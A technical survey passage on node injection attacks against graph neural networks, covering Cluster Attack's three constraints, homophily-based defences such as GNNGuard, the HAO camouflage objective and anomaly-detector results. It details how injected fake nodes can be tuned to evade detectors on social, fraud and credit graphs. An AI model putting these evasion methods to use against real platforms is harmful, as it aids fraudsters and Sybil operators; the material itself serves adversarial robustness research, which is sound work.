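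Fraudsters can add edges to ordinary targets as camouflage. Ban and Duan allow for this by looking for blocks in which at least one side has no edges to the outside. Their method can still find fake accounts that follow many celebrities, as long as few genuine users follow the targets those accounts were hired to promote. This condition wouldn't hold for victims with many genuine neighbours.

The second-largest Sybil group on Renren shows how visible shared targets can be. Its 631 Sybils had over a million edges to 21,014 genuine users, so those users had about 50 Sybil friends each on average. Removing the 1,153 links among the Sybils would not change that pattern. In the largest group, genuine users had only about 1.5 Sybil friends each on average, so a search for shared targets would have found much less overlap.

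Banning links between injected nodes does not protect them from a search for nodes that share neighbours, because they can still connect to the same victims. Cluster Attack prevents this by also allowing each victim only one new edge, a limit SEGIA lacks.

The same method works for shared internet addresses, phone numbers and device identifiers. Ban and Duan use these as the targets and reverse the score so that heavily shared items count for more. A thousand accounts that log in from one address look suspicious regardless of their friendships. The 2025 survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan lists such checks among those a platform can run at registration, before an account has any edges.

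### Why effective features look out of place

Graph neural networks offer another way to find injected nodes, by comparing their features with those of their neighbours. Chen and colleagues define the node-centric homophily of a node u, its similarity to the nodes it links to, as

$$h_u=\operatorname{sim}(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}X_j$$

where X_u holds the node's features, N(u) is the set of its neighbours, and d is the number of edges at a node. The vector r_u is a weighted sum of the neighbours' features. For the similarity, they use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

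Injection attacks usually choose features by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker repeatedly changes the injected features in the direction that most increases the model's error, keeping them within an allowed range. This can make an injected node less similar to its victim. For example, suppose the victim has features (1, 0), and the model puts a node in the second class if its second feature is larger than its first. An injected node starts at (1, 1), and each step lowers its first feature by 0.5 and raises its second by 0.5.

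| Steps | Injected features | Push towards the second class | Cosine similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 2.5) | 3 | −0.20 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | 4 | −0.32 |

The features that do the most damage are also the least like the victim's. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model without the nonlinear function and with idealised features that encode each node's class. In this setting, the similarity between the injected node and the victim never rises during the optimisation, and it ends up lower than if the attacker had instead added an edge to an existing node.

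Before the model merges the neighbours' values, a defender can exploit this by deleting every edge between nodes that are too dissimilar. With a similarity cut-off of zero, the edge in the example disappears after the second step, and the injected node then has no influence. GNNGuard works roughly this way. Under the same idealised conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable cut-off makes such an injection attack no more harmful than the modification attack it was derived from, reversing the advantage injection has against an undefended model.

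This defence examines the edge between an injected node and its victim, which every attack needs in some form, so it does not depend on links between injected nodes.

### Adding a homophily constraint

Chen and colleagues responded with a constraint of their own, the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). The attacker still tries to increase the model's error, but with a reward for injected nodes that resemble their neighbours. In terms of the attack loss L, which the attacker wants to make small, the objective is

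$$\min\; L(G')-\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u\ \text{injected}}h_u$$

where G′ is the attacked graph, m is the number of injected nodes and λ sets how much similarity counts. It is a soft constraint, unlike the ban on links. Chen and colleagues explain that a hard limit on homophily would simply delete every injected edge, because ordinary optimisation takes no account of similarity.

The constraint weakens the attack. Without it, if both features in the example must stay between −3 and 3, the strongest injected node is (−3, 3), with a push of 6. Keeping the cosine above zero requires a positive first feature, so the push must stay below 3.

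Chen and colleagues tested attacks with and without HAO against 38 defence models on six datasets. The next table gives the highest accuracy that any homophily-based defence retained. The attack they call PGD picks its edges at random, and TDGIA picks nodes that seem vulnerable.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 74.7% | 84.9% | 68.2% |
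| PGD with HAO | 52.6% | 69.1% | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.5% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 49.4% |
| Network that ignores edges | 61.8% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

The attacks barely affected the best defence on Cora and Citeseer without HAO. In six of the eight cases with HAO, accuracy fell below that of a network that ignores edges.

The effect was smaller against other defences. On Cora, the most robust models, which combined several protections, still reached 78.0% accuracy under PGD with HAO and 79.5% under TDGIA with HAO. HAO lowered average accuracy across all the defence models by 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on the attack and dataset. Against an undefended GCN, HAO made the attacks slightly weaker.

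These results show how much "unnoticeable" depends on the detector. Chen and colleagues treat getting past homophily-based defences as an approximate test of their constraint, but passing shows only that the injected nodes resemble their neighbours. The nodes could still look unlike every other node in the graph.

### Detectors that compare injected nodes with the whole graph

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, tested whether injected nodes escape five standard anomaly detectors, which flag data points that differ from most of the others. Each detector received a numerical summary of every node's features and surroundings. The main test used G-NIA, an attack that, according to Choi and colleagues, makes no links between injected nodes.

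On ogbn-products, the detectors found 98% of the nodes injected by G-NIA, and 91% when HAO was added. G-NIA alone made the model misclassify about 99% of its targets, but only about 20% after the detectors removed the nodes they flagged. With HAO, the rate after removal was between 24% and 32%, depending on the detector, compared with about 25% when the same detectors filtered the clean graph. For this attack, neither the absence of links nor the homophily constraint was enough to hide the injected nodes.

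Results on a graph of Reddit posts show that HAO can work well against one kind of defence and fail against another. The figures are percentages of targets misclassified. For the five anomaly detectors, only the lowest and highest rates are given.

| Attack | After anomaly detection | With GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2–9.3% | 17.6% |
| PGD | 9.7–14.9% | 24.8% |
| PGD with HAO | 11.9–13.5% | 52.2% |
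| TDGIA | 10.9–20.2% | 26.3% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 8.2–9.5% | 50.5% |
| G-NIA | 8.2% | 18.0% |
| G-NIA with HAO | 8.2–8.6% | 14.8% |

HAO roughly doubled the success of PGD and TDGIA against GNNGuard, much as Chen and colleagues would have predicted. Against anomaly detection, HAO weakened TDGIA so much that the attack had no effect. One likely reason is that cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. An injected node's feature vector can point in the same direction as its neighbours' and still have values far too large or too regular for the graph.

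After filtering, some attacked graphs have slightly lower error rates than the clean one. This would make sense if each detector removes a fixed number of nodes, because all the nodes removed from a clean graph would be genuine. Such a detector has an easier task in these experiments than it would in practice. Tao and colleagues injected 2,099 nodes into the products graph, about one for every five original nodes. If an attacker adds only four nodes to Cora, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine nodes produces about 27 false alarms, and someone has to separate the four injected nodes from them.

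HAO did better on ogbn-arxiv, where PGD with HAO still caused 52% to 53% misclassification after anomaly detection, compared with 30% on the clean graph. The 91% detection rate comes from one attack on one graph, tested by researchers who were comparing HAO with their own method.

That method, CANA, trains the attack to fool a second network, which is trained alongside it to distinguish the surroundings of injected nodes from those of ordinary ones. With CANA, G-NIA caused 55% to 57% of targets on ogbn-products to be misclassified after anomaly detection, and 45% to 51% on Reddit. The gain on ogbn-arxiv was small, with rates of 33% to 35%. CANA also helped G-NIA little against GNNGuard, with a rate of 24% on Reddit.

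### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks build in similarity from the start. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced QUGIA, which appeared earlier as QUAGIA in the comparison with SEGIA. It starts from the victim's features, changes a limited number of them, and links the injected node to the victim and some of the victim's neighbours. Because those neighbours are already linked to the victim, the new edges form triangles, which should also make the injected nodes harder for a clustering-based detector to spot.

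Liu and colleagues confirmed that HAO weakens attacks on undefended models. On Cora with 5% injected nodes, adding it to TDGIA raised the average score of three undefended models from 0.899 to 0.929, where a lower score means a stronger attack. For GNNGuard and two related defences, it lowered the score from 0.984 to 0.909. These defences made almost no difference to QUGIA, which scored 0.815 without them and 0.818 with them.

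They also compared the distribution of node-centric homophily before and after the attacks on two datasets. TDGIA alone shifted it far from the clean graph, HAO reduced the shift, and QUGIA stayed close to the clean distribution. On their version of Citeseer, QUGIA moved a small number of nodes from a similarity of around 0.9 to around 0.7. HAO worked less well on discrete features, probably because it relies on gradients. But all three defended models use homophily, so these results don't show whether QUGIA would get past the anomaly detectors that defeated G-NIA.

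SEGIA's high success rates against GNNGuard in 2026 also suggest that this defence has become a fairly weak test of whether an attack is noticeable.

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoor attacks, a different threat that poses a similar detection problem. In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a trigger, often a small group of injected nodes, to some training nodes so that the model later misclassifies any node that carries it. The paper measured how similar nodes were to their neighbours on ogbn-arxiv. The average similarity was 0.83 for clean nodes, while for trigger nodes it was −0.10 under an attack called GTA, 0.09 under DPGBA and 0.80 under UGBA.

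UGBA makes its triggers similar to the nodes they attach to, while DPGBA makes its triggers fit the overall distribution of the data. DPGBA's triggers still differ noticeably from their neighbours, so fitting in with the whole graph doesn't guarantee fitting in locally. G-NIA with HAO has the reverse problem, because its injected nodes fit in locally but stand out from the graph as a whole. The evidence from UGBA and DPGBA applies only partly to unlinked injected nodes, since in backdoor attacks the attacker also interferes with training and the nodes in a trigger are often linked to each other.

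Where nodes carry text, a person can also detect injected nodes by reading it. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* cites an earlier finding that attacks that inject nodes with written text become less effective as the text becomes easier to interpret. A program that checks only edges might miss an injected paper with unusual numerical features, but a reader would notice a nonsensical abstract.

### What the ban removes

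Banning links between injected nodes hides them from detectors that need such edges, including those that search for a narrow cut. The ban doesn't change the nodes' features, the victims they share, or the requests and devices behind them, and it can strengthen one of these other signals.

The injected node in the last row of the feature example, with features (−1, 3), has a node-centric homophily of −0.32 if its only neighbour is the victim. Suppose the victim has two other edges, and the attacker links the injected node to a second injected node with the same features and no other edges. The first node's homophily rises to 0.98 because most of its neighbourhood now resembles it. A detector that scores each node against its whole neighbourhood would not flag it. Banning links between injected nodes prevents this. A defence that compares the two ends of each edge would detect the attack with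 or without the extra link, because the edge to the victim has a similarity of −0.32 in both cases.

Whether unlinked nodes are harder to find therefore depends on the detectors in use. Running MonTi with and without links between injected nodes would show how much the ban weakens the attack, and could also show how many of the nodes each type of detector finds. Until someone measures this, the ban is easier to defend as a description of how spammers on Renren behaved than as a guarantee that a detector will miss the injected nodes.

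## Keeping the labels of the victims' neighbours unchanged

The detectors discussed so far examine edges, features or behaviour. An attack can also show up in the model's predictions, because changing one node's label often shifts the predictions for the nodes around it. *Query-based Adversarial Attacks on Graph with Fake Nodes* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Cluster Attack, therefore adds a third rule that the attacker should change the victims' labels without changing their neighbours' labels.

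### How a change spreads past the victim

With one injected node linked to v in the toy graph, v holds (3 − t)/4 after the first layer, while its neighbours a and b still hold 1. In the second layer, both neighbours average in v's altered value:

$$a:\ \frac12\left(1+\frac{3-t}{4}\right)=\frac{7-t}{8}\qquad\qquad b:\ \frac13\left(1+\frac{3-t}{4}+1\right)=\frac{11-t}{12}$$

At t = 5, the victim's final value is −0.125, so it changes class. Node a drops from 1 to 0.25 and node b from 1 to 0.5, so both keep their class, but by a smaller margin. Node a changes class when t exceeds 7, and node b when t exceeds 11.

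A one-layer model has no such side effect, because a would average in v's original feature. Each extra layer carries the injected feature one step further. With three layers the feature reaches c, but c changes class only when t exceeds 23. *GRAPHTEXTACK* includes an approximate bound on these shifts for every node within two hops of an injected node, and the bound depends partly on the affected node's degree.

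In the toy graph, a neighbour of v with d edges, all to nodes with features of +1, changes class when t exceeds 4d + 3. A neighbour with ten edges keeps its class until t = 43, so the neighbours at risk are mainly those with few other edges. Neighbours shared by several victims are also at risk. If a node has two edges, both to victims, and each victim has its own injected node, the shared neighbour changes class at t = 5 instead of 11.

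In a GCN the effect reaches slightly further than the injected features do. A GCN weights v's value at b by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_b\,d_v}}$$

where each degree includes the node's edge to itself. The new edge raises v's degree from 3 to 4, which lowers this weight from 0.33 to 0.29. That changes b's value in the first layer and c's in the second, even though c is three hops from the injected node. The shift is small, but it means that a two-layer GCN can alter the scores of nodes two hops from a victim.

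### Which nodes the attacker protects

The protected nodes are the victims' k-hop neighbourhood, written 𝒩ₖ(Φ_A), where Φ_A is the set of victims. If v is the only victim, the protected nodes are a and b for k = 1, and a, b and c for k = 2. If two victims share an edge, each is in the other's neighbourhood, so the protected set has to exclude victims. Otherwise, the attacker would be trying to both change and preserve the same label.

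Preserving the neighbours' labels is much stricter than preserving the model's overall accuracy, which is the more common test. *VertexSerum* (2023), an attack that poisons a graph to infer its links, counts a small change in accuracy as evidence of stealth because the vendor would then have no reason to stop using the graph. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a backdoor attack, reports accuracy on clean data beside the attack's success rate. But *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) points out that a successful attack on a few chosen nodes may barely reduce overall accuracy. Ten average victims in Cora have about 40 neighbours in total, or 1.5% of the graph's nodes, so even if all 40 changed from a correct label to a wrong one, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 percentage points.

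Some threat models forbid the attacker from altering certain nodes. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) excludes any node whose degree is above a threshold, since celebrities' accounts, for example, are hard to get at. Cluster Attack instead requires that the labels of protected nodes stay unchanged. Its attacker cannot reach these nodes directly either, because injected nodes can link only to victims, but a protected node's label can still change through a victim.

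The attacker protects the victims' neighbours, by keeping their labels unchanged, only to avoid attention. In papers on defence, protecting nodes means making the victims harder to attack.

### The room between changing the victim and changing its neighbours

In the toy graph with one injected node, an attacker who chooses t between 4.33 and 7 changes only the victim's class. The width of this range depends on where the attacker puts a second injected node. The table gives the range of t in which v changes class while a and b keep theirs. The GCN column uses the same simplifications as before.

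| Placement | Two layers, plain means | Two layers, GCN weights | Three layers, plain means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at v | 4.33 to 7 | 3.57 to 5.94 | 4.19 to 5.40 |
| Two at v, not linked | 2.57 to 4 | 1.97 to 3.27 | 2.30 to 3.17 |
| One at v, a second behind it | 3.36 to 7 | 3.16 to 7.27 | 2.72 to 4.65 |

A second direct edge makes both the victim and a easier to change, and the width of the window shrinks from 2.67 to 1.43. With three direct edges, the window runs only from 2 to 3.

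The relay in the last row avoids this, because the second injected node is three hops from a, too far to affect it in a two-layer model. Adding more relayed nodes therefore widens the window further. The relay still leaves the widest of the three windows in the three-layer model, where the relayed feature reaches a.

The ban on links between injected nodes rules out the relay, which makes it harder for the attacker to keep the neighbours' labels unchanged. A cap of one new edge per victim makes this easier, because it also rules out the case in the second row, where the window is narrow.

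Two other ways of changing v leave no window at all. One is to link the second injected node to a, which changes a's class before v's. The other is a modification attack that sets v's own feature to −t. The final values are then

$$v:\ \frac{11-7t}{18}\qquad\qquad a:\ \frac{7-5t}{12}$$

so a changes class at t = 1.4 and v only at about 1.57. Node a has no other neighbours, and v's feature carries more weight in a's prediction than in v's own. An attacker who has to protect a is therefore better off injecting a node than editing the victim's feature, at least in this graph.

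### A penalty with a price

Cluster Attack combines the two aims in one objective:

$$\min_{G^{+}}\ \sum_{v\in\Phi_A}\ell(G^{+},v)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{u\in\mathcal N_k(\Phi_A)}\ell_{\mathcal N}(G^{+},u)$$

Here G⁺ is the attacked graph, and the limits on injected nodes and new edges apply as before. The first sum is small when the victims have the labels the attacker wants, and the second is small when the protected neighbours keep their labels. The constant λ weights the second sum, so the attacker ignores the neighbours if λ is zero.

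Both losses measure a margin, the gap between two of the model's scores for a node. With f for the scores on the attacked graph, they are

$$\ell(G^{+},v)=\max\Big(\max_{y\neq y_t} f_{v,y}-f_{v,y_t},\,0\Big)$$

$$\ell_{\mathcal N}(G^{+},u)=\max\Big(\max_{y\neq y_g} f_{u,y}-f_{u,y_g},\,0\Big)$$

where y_t is the wrong label the attacker has chosen for the victim and y_g is the label the model gave the protected node on the clean graph. Protecting a neighbour thus works like attacking it with its present label as the target.

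Suppose a protected node has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first belongs to its clean label. The margin is 0.3 − 0.6, which is negative, so the loss is zero. If the attack moves the scores to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the label changes and the loss is 0.1.

The second formula takes the maximum of zero and the whole difference in scores, so a protected node adds nothing as long as it keeps its label. Clipping each difference at zero before taking the largest would give the same result. But if the zero were placed among the rival scores, before the subtraction, it would have no effect, because probabilities are never negative. The node with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then contribute −0.3, and the attacker could offset the penalty for a changed label by making other neighbours more confident.

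A neighbour's loss is also zero when it only just keeps its label. In the toy graph with one injected node and t = 6.9, a's final value falls from 1 to 0.0125, but its loss is still zero. This drop would show up in a monitor that records scores but not in one that records only labels.

The second sum is a penalty, not a hard constraint, so the attacker may change a neighbour's label if doing so lowers the victim loss enough. In the toy graph, suppose that each node's score for the first class is its final value, that its score for the second class is minus that value, and that t can only be 4 or 8. At t = 4, v keeps its class with a final value of 1/16, which gives a victim loss of 0.125. At t = 8, v changes class but so does a, with a final value of −1/8 and a protected loss of 0.25. The total loss is therefore 0.125 at t = 4 and 0.25λ at t = 8, so the attacker changes both labels if λ is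 below 0.5 and neither if λ is above 0.5.

In practice, Wang and colleagues take the square root of each victim's loss, to favour victims that are already close to changing. In this example that raises the break-even value of λ to about 1.41. They do not take the root of the protected neighbours' losses, so a neighbour just past the boundary adds little to the total loss even when λ is large. With λ = 10, a margin of 0.001 adds 0.01.

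The label y_g is the model's prediction before the attack, not the true label. If the model had already misclassified a neighbour, the attacker tries to preserve the error, and a correction would count as a side effect. The GCN that Ju and colleagues attacked classified 81.5% of Cora's test nodes correctly, so a similar model would be wrong about nearly one neighbour in five. A high share of unchanged labels therefore doesn't show that the attack left the neighbours correctly classified. Preserving the model's original predictions is still the right choice for hiding an attack, because anyone checking for changes would compare the new outputs with them. They are also the only labels the attacker can get, since it can query the model but can't see the true labels.

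### The test on Cora

Wang and colleagues varied λ in attacks on a GCN on Cora, with four injected nodes, ten randomly chosen victims, ten new edges and k = 1. They ran each setting 100 times. For comparison, they applied the same penalty to a version of Nettack that adds injected nodes one at a time and to an earlier greedy method called Fake Node Attack. At λ = 0, the success rates were 72% for Cluster Attack, 70% for the adapted Nettack and 52% for Fake Node Attack.

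As λ rose, more protected nodes kept their labels, but fewer victims changed theirs. From λ = 10 upwards, nearly all the protected nodes kept their labels. Cluster Attack had the highest success rate of the three attacks. The penalty also protected neighbours in the other two.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker who wants to protect the neighbours can set a large λ. But an attack that fails on every victim also leaves the neighbours unchanged, so some of the gain in unchanged labels may come from victims whose labels the attack no longer changes. Counting changed neighbours only around the victims whose labels did change would separate the two effects. If that count fell as λ rose, the attack would be finding ways to change a victim's label without changing its neighbours' labels. If it stayed the same, the penalty would only be making the attack fail on some victims.

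The share of unchanged labels also needs to be read against the number of protected nodes and victims. If 95% of labels stayed the same in a run with about 40 protected nodes, two neighbours' labels would still have changed, or one for every five victims.

In their other experiments, Wang and colleagues set λ to zero unless they state otherwise, which switches off the protection. Their comparisons across numbers of victims and injected nodes therefore measure an attack under two of the three constraints, and the success rates don't apply to an attack that also protects the victims' neighbours.

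### Who would notice a changed neighbour

Wang and colleagues argue that side effects on other nodes make an attack easier to detect, but they do not test this with a detector. A changed label would reveal the attack only to someone who had the earlier label, compared it with the new one and found the difference surprising.

A change in a neighbour's predicted label is less surprising if predicted labels often change without an attack. In *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained the same model 50 times on the same unattacked graph, changing only the random starting weights, and measured how often two of the models disagreed about a test node. For a two-layer GCN, the average disagreement ranged from 1.6% to 10.5% over seven datasets, although overall accuracy hardly varied. On Citeseer, it was 7.3%. Among the nodes that a model got wrong,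 up to a third had a different label in another run.

At the Citeseer rate, retraining alone would change the labels of about three of 40 neighbours. An operator who retrains the model regularly would therefore see a few changed labels around any ten nodes, attacked or not. The nodes whose labels are most likely to change in an attack also overlap with those whose labels change between training runs. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that nodes central in the network were less likely to change between runs, and the toy graph suggests that well-connected neighbours are the hardest to change by attack.

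Cluster Attack is an evasion attack, however, so the model stays frozen. If the model's output has no random element, every changed label results from a change in the graph, and an operator could trace it to recent edges. Ordinary users also add edges, and Klabunde and Lemmerich did not measure how many labels those edges change in a live network. Retraining probably scatters changed labels more widely than an attack does, so an operator could also notice that three changed labels are next to one new account rather than spread across the graph.

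The people represented by the neighbouring nodes may notice a changed label before the operator does. In a credit network, one of the settings Wang and colleagues have in mind, a customer whose rating drops has a reason to complain. The best evidence on such side effects comes from outside GNNs. *WebGraph* (2021) describes a classifier that uses the graph of a web page's scripts, requests and stored data to detect advertising and tracking resources. In its robustness tests, a tracking company adds or rearranges resources so that the classifier stops flagging its own. These changes can also make the classifier flag harmless parts of the page, which a browser would then block. If this breaks the page and the user leaves, the company can no longer track them there.

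The tests covered 100 pages. The simulated attacker chose each change by weighing the switches it wanted against those it didn't, much as λ does. The results at two limits on how far the attacker could enlarge the graph were:

| Growth of the graph | Attacker's resources that escaped flagging | Harmless resources newly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38.6% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 52.5% | 3.9% |

Individual pages differed widely from the averages. At 20% growth, the median page had no newly flagged harmless resources, and on 13 pages the attacker succeeded completely without causing any. On nine pages, the rate of unwanted switches was higher than the attacker's success rate. Adding even one node changes the graph properties of everything above it on the page, which makes the side effects hard to control.

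Two reviewers then opened 21 of the pages with unwanted switches and blocked the newly flagged resources. Three pages lost a main function, such as logging in or searching, and two lost a minor one. So users of most pages with unwanted switches would have seen nothing wrong.

*WebGraph* also includes a "careless" attacker, which ignores damage to resources other than its own. Its success rate was hardly better, so protecting other people's nodes barely reduced the attacker's success in this setting, whereas in the Cora test success fell as λ rose. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but the careless attacker is a useful control that the Cora test lacks.

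### Whether the attacker sees enough to protect anyone

To keep a neighbour's label unchanged, the attacker has to know the original label and whether it has changed. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sees the victims and their k-hop neighbours and can query the model for these nodes' scores. With k = 1, the attacker doesn't see the neighbour's own neighbours, so it can't work out the neighbour's new score in advance, but it can try a change and query again.

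By default, this attack is allowed one query per feature for each victim and each injected node. For Cora, with 1,433 features, ten victims and four injected nodes, that makes 20,062 queries, each returning the scores of all the victims and their neighbours. An operator who logs queries might notice this pattern more readily than a few changed labels.

The attacker sees and protects only the nodes within k hops of a victim, so k = 1 leaves out nodes two hops away. In a two-layer GCN, the new edges can still shift these nodes' scores a little by changing the victims' degrees. In a three-layer model, the injected features reach them as well. To protect every node whose score can change, the attacker needs k to be at least the number of layers in the GCN, which a black-box attacker doesn't know.

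A larger k soon becomes impractical in a dense graph. In GossipCop-S, the news graph that Choi and colleagues used, an average node has about 470 neighbours, so even k = 1 gives hundreds of protected nodes per victim. Most of them would keep their labels anyway, since changing one of a node's hundreds of edges has little effect on it. The rule restricts the attacker most in sparse graphs, where the neighbours are few enough to monitor and their labels are easy to change.

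### Attacks that gain from the neighbours

Many attackers have no reason to keep the labels of a victim's neighbours unchanged. An untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set, so every test node is a target and changing a neighbour's label is a further success.

Liu and colleagues built QUGIA (2025) around this. Because a change at one node affects the nodes next to it, they widen the area under attack from the victim to the victim and its immediate neighbours. They stop there because influence fades with distance. Their loss adds up, over the victim's neighbours in the test set,

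$$\max\Big(f_{u,y_u}-\max_{c\neq y_u}f_{u,c},\,-0.05\Big)$$

where y_u is the neighbour's label. This is the margin from Cluster Attack's protected loss with the sign reversed. QUGIA lowers it by pushing neighbours across the boundary, and stops once a neighbour is 0.05 past it. The attack also starts with the victims that have the most neighbours in the test set, where there is most to gain.

GAIM, which changes the features of existing nodes, makes the number of affected neighbours its criterion for choosing where to act. For each candidate node i, it finds the neighbours whose predicted label some permitted change at i could alter, and scores the candidate by

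$$S_i=\max_{c}\,|\mathcal M_{ic}|$$

where 𝓜_ic is the set of those neighbours that would move to class c. All the counted neighbours must move to the same class, because features that push neighbours towards different classes could cancel out when the attacker combines them. In the toy graph, setting v's feature to −2 changes the label of a, and setting it to −4 changes b's as well, so v's score rises from one to two. An attacker with protected neighbours would want a score of zero.

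Attacks on chosen victims can also benefit when the victims are close together. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) introduced G-NIA and tested it on groups of three targets at most two hops apart, using one injected node to change the labels of all three. The misclassification rates were 92.6% on Reddit, 95.4% on ogbn-products and 63.5% on Citeseer. If the attacker had wanted to change only one target, the other two were close enough to have been protected nodes. On Reddit and ogbn-products, one injected node could evidently change several nearby labels at once, but the results don't show how often a single target would have changed alone.

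### Measuring collateral changes

Few papers report what happens to the labels of a victim's neighbours. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), a typical example, injects nodes with written text, and its objective measures only whether the target keeps its label. Its constraints limit the number of injected nodes and their degree. Nettack's tests for noticeable changes don't check neighbours' labels either.

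*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) does include a penalty for side effects, in a different kind of attack. The GNN is damaged when its operator removes the influence of certain nodes on request, which is called unlearning. The attacker wants the model to fail after its own request but to work normally when the operator unlearns other people's nodes, and a penalty term weighted by λ serves the second aim. Without this term, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on Citeseer fell from 0.738 to 0.652 after harmless requests. Adding it barely weakened the attack. This is the opposite of the trade-off on Cora, but preserving the model's general performance, as this penalty does, may be easier than preserving the labels of particular neighbours.

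*CohortHijack* (2026) comes closer to the measurement that graph attacks need. It studies software that labels single cells partly by the labels of similar cells, and an attacker who changes one cell's label by removing others from the data. Beside the share of targets that change, it defines a collateral flip rate,

$$G=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal E}\mathbb I\big[\hat y_i^{\text{attacked}}\neq\hat y_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

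where 𝓔 is a set of cells that are neither targets nor removed, and 𝕀 is 1 when the label has changed and 0 otherwise. Like Cluster Attack's protected loss, it compares predictions with earlier predictions and ignores the truth.

One could report the same rate for an injection attack, but it would depend heavily on the choice of 𝓔. For example, if an attack on ten victims in Cora changes the labels of three of their neighbours, the rate is about 0.1% over the whole graph but 7.5% over the victims' neighbours.

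## The three constraints combined in one attack

Cluster Attack, which Wang and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2022, applies all three rules at once and also limits what the attacker can see. The attacker may choose any edges that satisfy

$$A_{\text{inj}}=0,\qquad \sum_i B_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j \text{ is a victim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so injected nodes link only to victims, and each victim gains exactly one edge. A penalty weighted by λ discourages changes to the labels of the victims' immediate neighbours. The attacker sees the features and edges of the victims, these neighbours and its own injected nodes. It doesn't know the model, but it can ask a limited number of times for the predicted scores of the nodes it sees.

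In Cluster Attack, seeing only part of the graph probably hinders the attacker less than it would under a looser edge rule. Every permitted edge ends at a victim, and the attacker can already see the victims. An attacker who could link injected nodes to anything would need to see the whole graph to find the best links.

The threat model has no feature budget, however. It measures an attack's size by the number of injected nodes and their edges. On Cora, where each feature is 0 or 1, an injected node may have any number of ones. On graphs with continuous features, the attack keeps each value between the lowest and highest in the graph. As the toy graph showed, a strict edge budget can still leave the attacker a lot of freedom if features have no budget.

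### Edges as groups of victims

Under the first two rules, choosing edges is the same as dividing the victims into groups, with one group for each injected node. Take four victims, v₁ to v₄, and two injected nodes, s₁ and s₂. If v₁ and v₂ form the first group and v₃ and v₄ the second, the attacker links s₁ to the first pair and s₂ to the second. The victims' four columns of B are then

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

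Every grouping gives a permitted matrix, because each victim belongs to exactly one group, so its column has exactly one 1. Every permitted matrix also gives a grouping, because the row of the 1 in a victim's column identifies the victim's group. Converting a grouping to its matrix and back returns the same grouping, so groupings and permitted matrices match one to one. Each of the four victims has two possible groups, so there are 2⁴ = 16 groupings.

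Two of the 16 assignments put all the victims in one group, eight split them three and one, and six split them two and two. Swapping the names s₁ and s₂ doesn't change which victims share an injected node, so there are eight different divisions.

The match between groupings and graphs depends on both rules. Without the ban on links between injected nodes, each grouping would correspond to two graphs, one with an edge between s₁ and s₂ and one without. Without any limit on edges, there would be 256 ways to connect the two injected nodes to the four victims, and a total budget of exactly four edges would still allow 70.

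Wang and colleagues set the total budget equal to the number of victims and write that each victim therefore gets one edge. The total alone doesn't guarantee this, because in 54 of the 70 patterns at least one victim gets two edges and another gets none. Their proof works because it also assumes one edge per victim. Under this assumption, the attacker must use an edge on every victim, even one whose label it has little chance of changing.

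With ten victims and four injected nodes, the rules allow 4¹⁰ (about 1.05 million) ways to assign victims to injected nodes, compared with about 848 million ways to place any ten edges between them. The attacker still can't test every assignment, because it would also have to find good features for each one.

### How the attack chooses the groups

The attack tries to group victims that the same injected features would affect. For each victim v, it temporarily links one injected node to v alone and searches for the features x that make the attack loss L smallest:

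$$AV(v)=\arg\min_x L(G^{+})$$

Wang and colleagues call the result the victim's adversarial vulnerability. For binary features, the search starts from random values, flips one feature at a time and keeps the flip if a query shows a lower loss. For continuous features, it uses queries to estimate which direction lowers the loss.

The attack then applies K-means, a standard clustering method, to these feature vectors. K-means looks for groups C₁, C₂ and so on, with centres c₁, c₂ and so on, that make the total squared distance small:

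$$D=\min\sum_i\sum_{v\in C_i}\|AV(v)-c_i\|^2$$

Suppose the best features against the four victims are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1). Grouping the first two together and the last two together puts the centres at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with a total squared distance of 0.08. Pairing the first victim with the fourth and the second with the third puts both centres at (0.5, 0.5) and raises the total to 1.36. An injected node with features (0.5, 0.5) would be a poor compromise for all four victims.

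Each centre gives the starting features for one injected node, and the attack uses its remaining queries to improve them. The attack chooses all the edges in one step and doesn't change them afterwards.

The matrices and groups match exactly, but K-means minimises a distance between feature vectors, not the attack's loss. Minimising that distance is useful only as far as it predicts which victims one injected node can change together.

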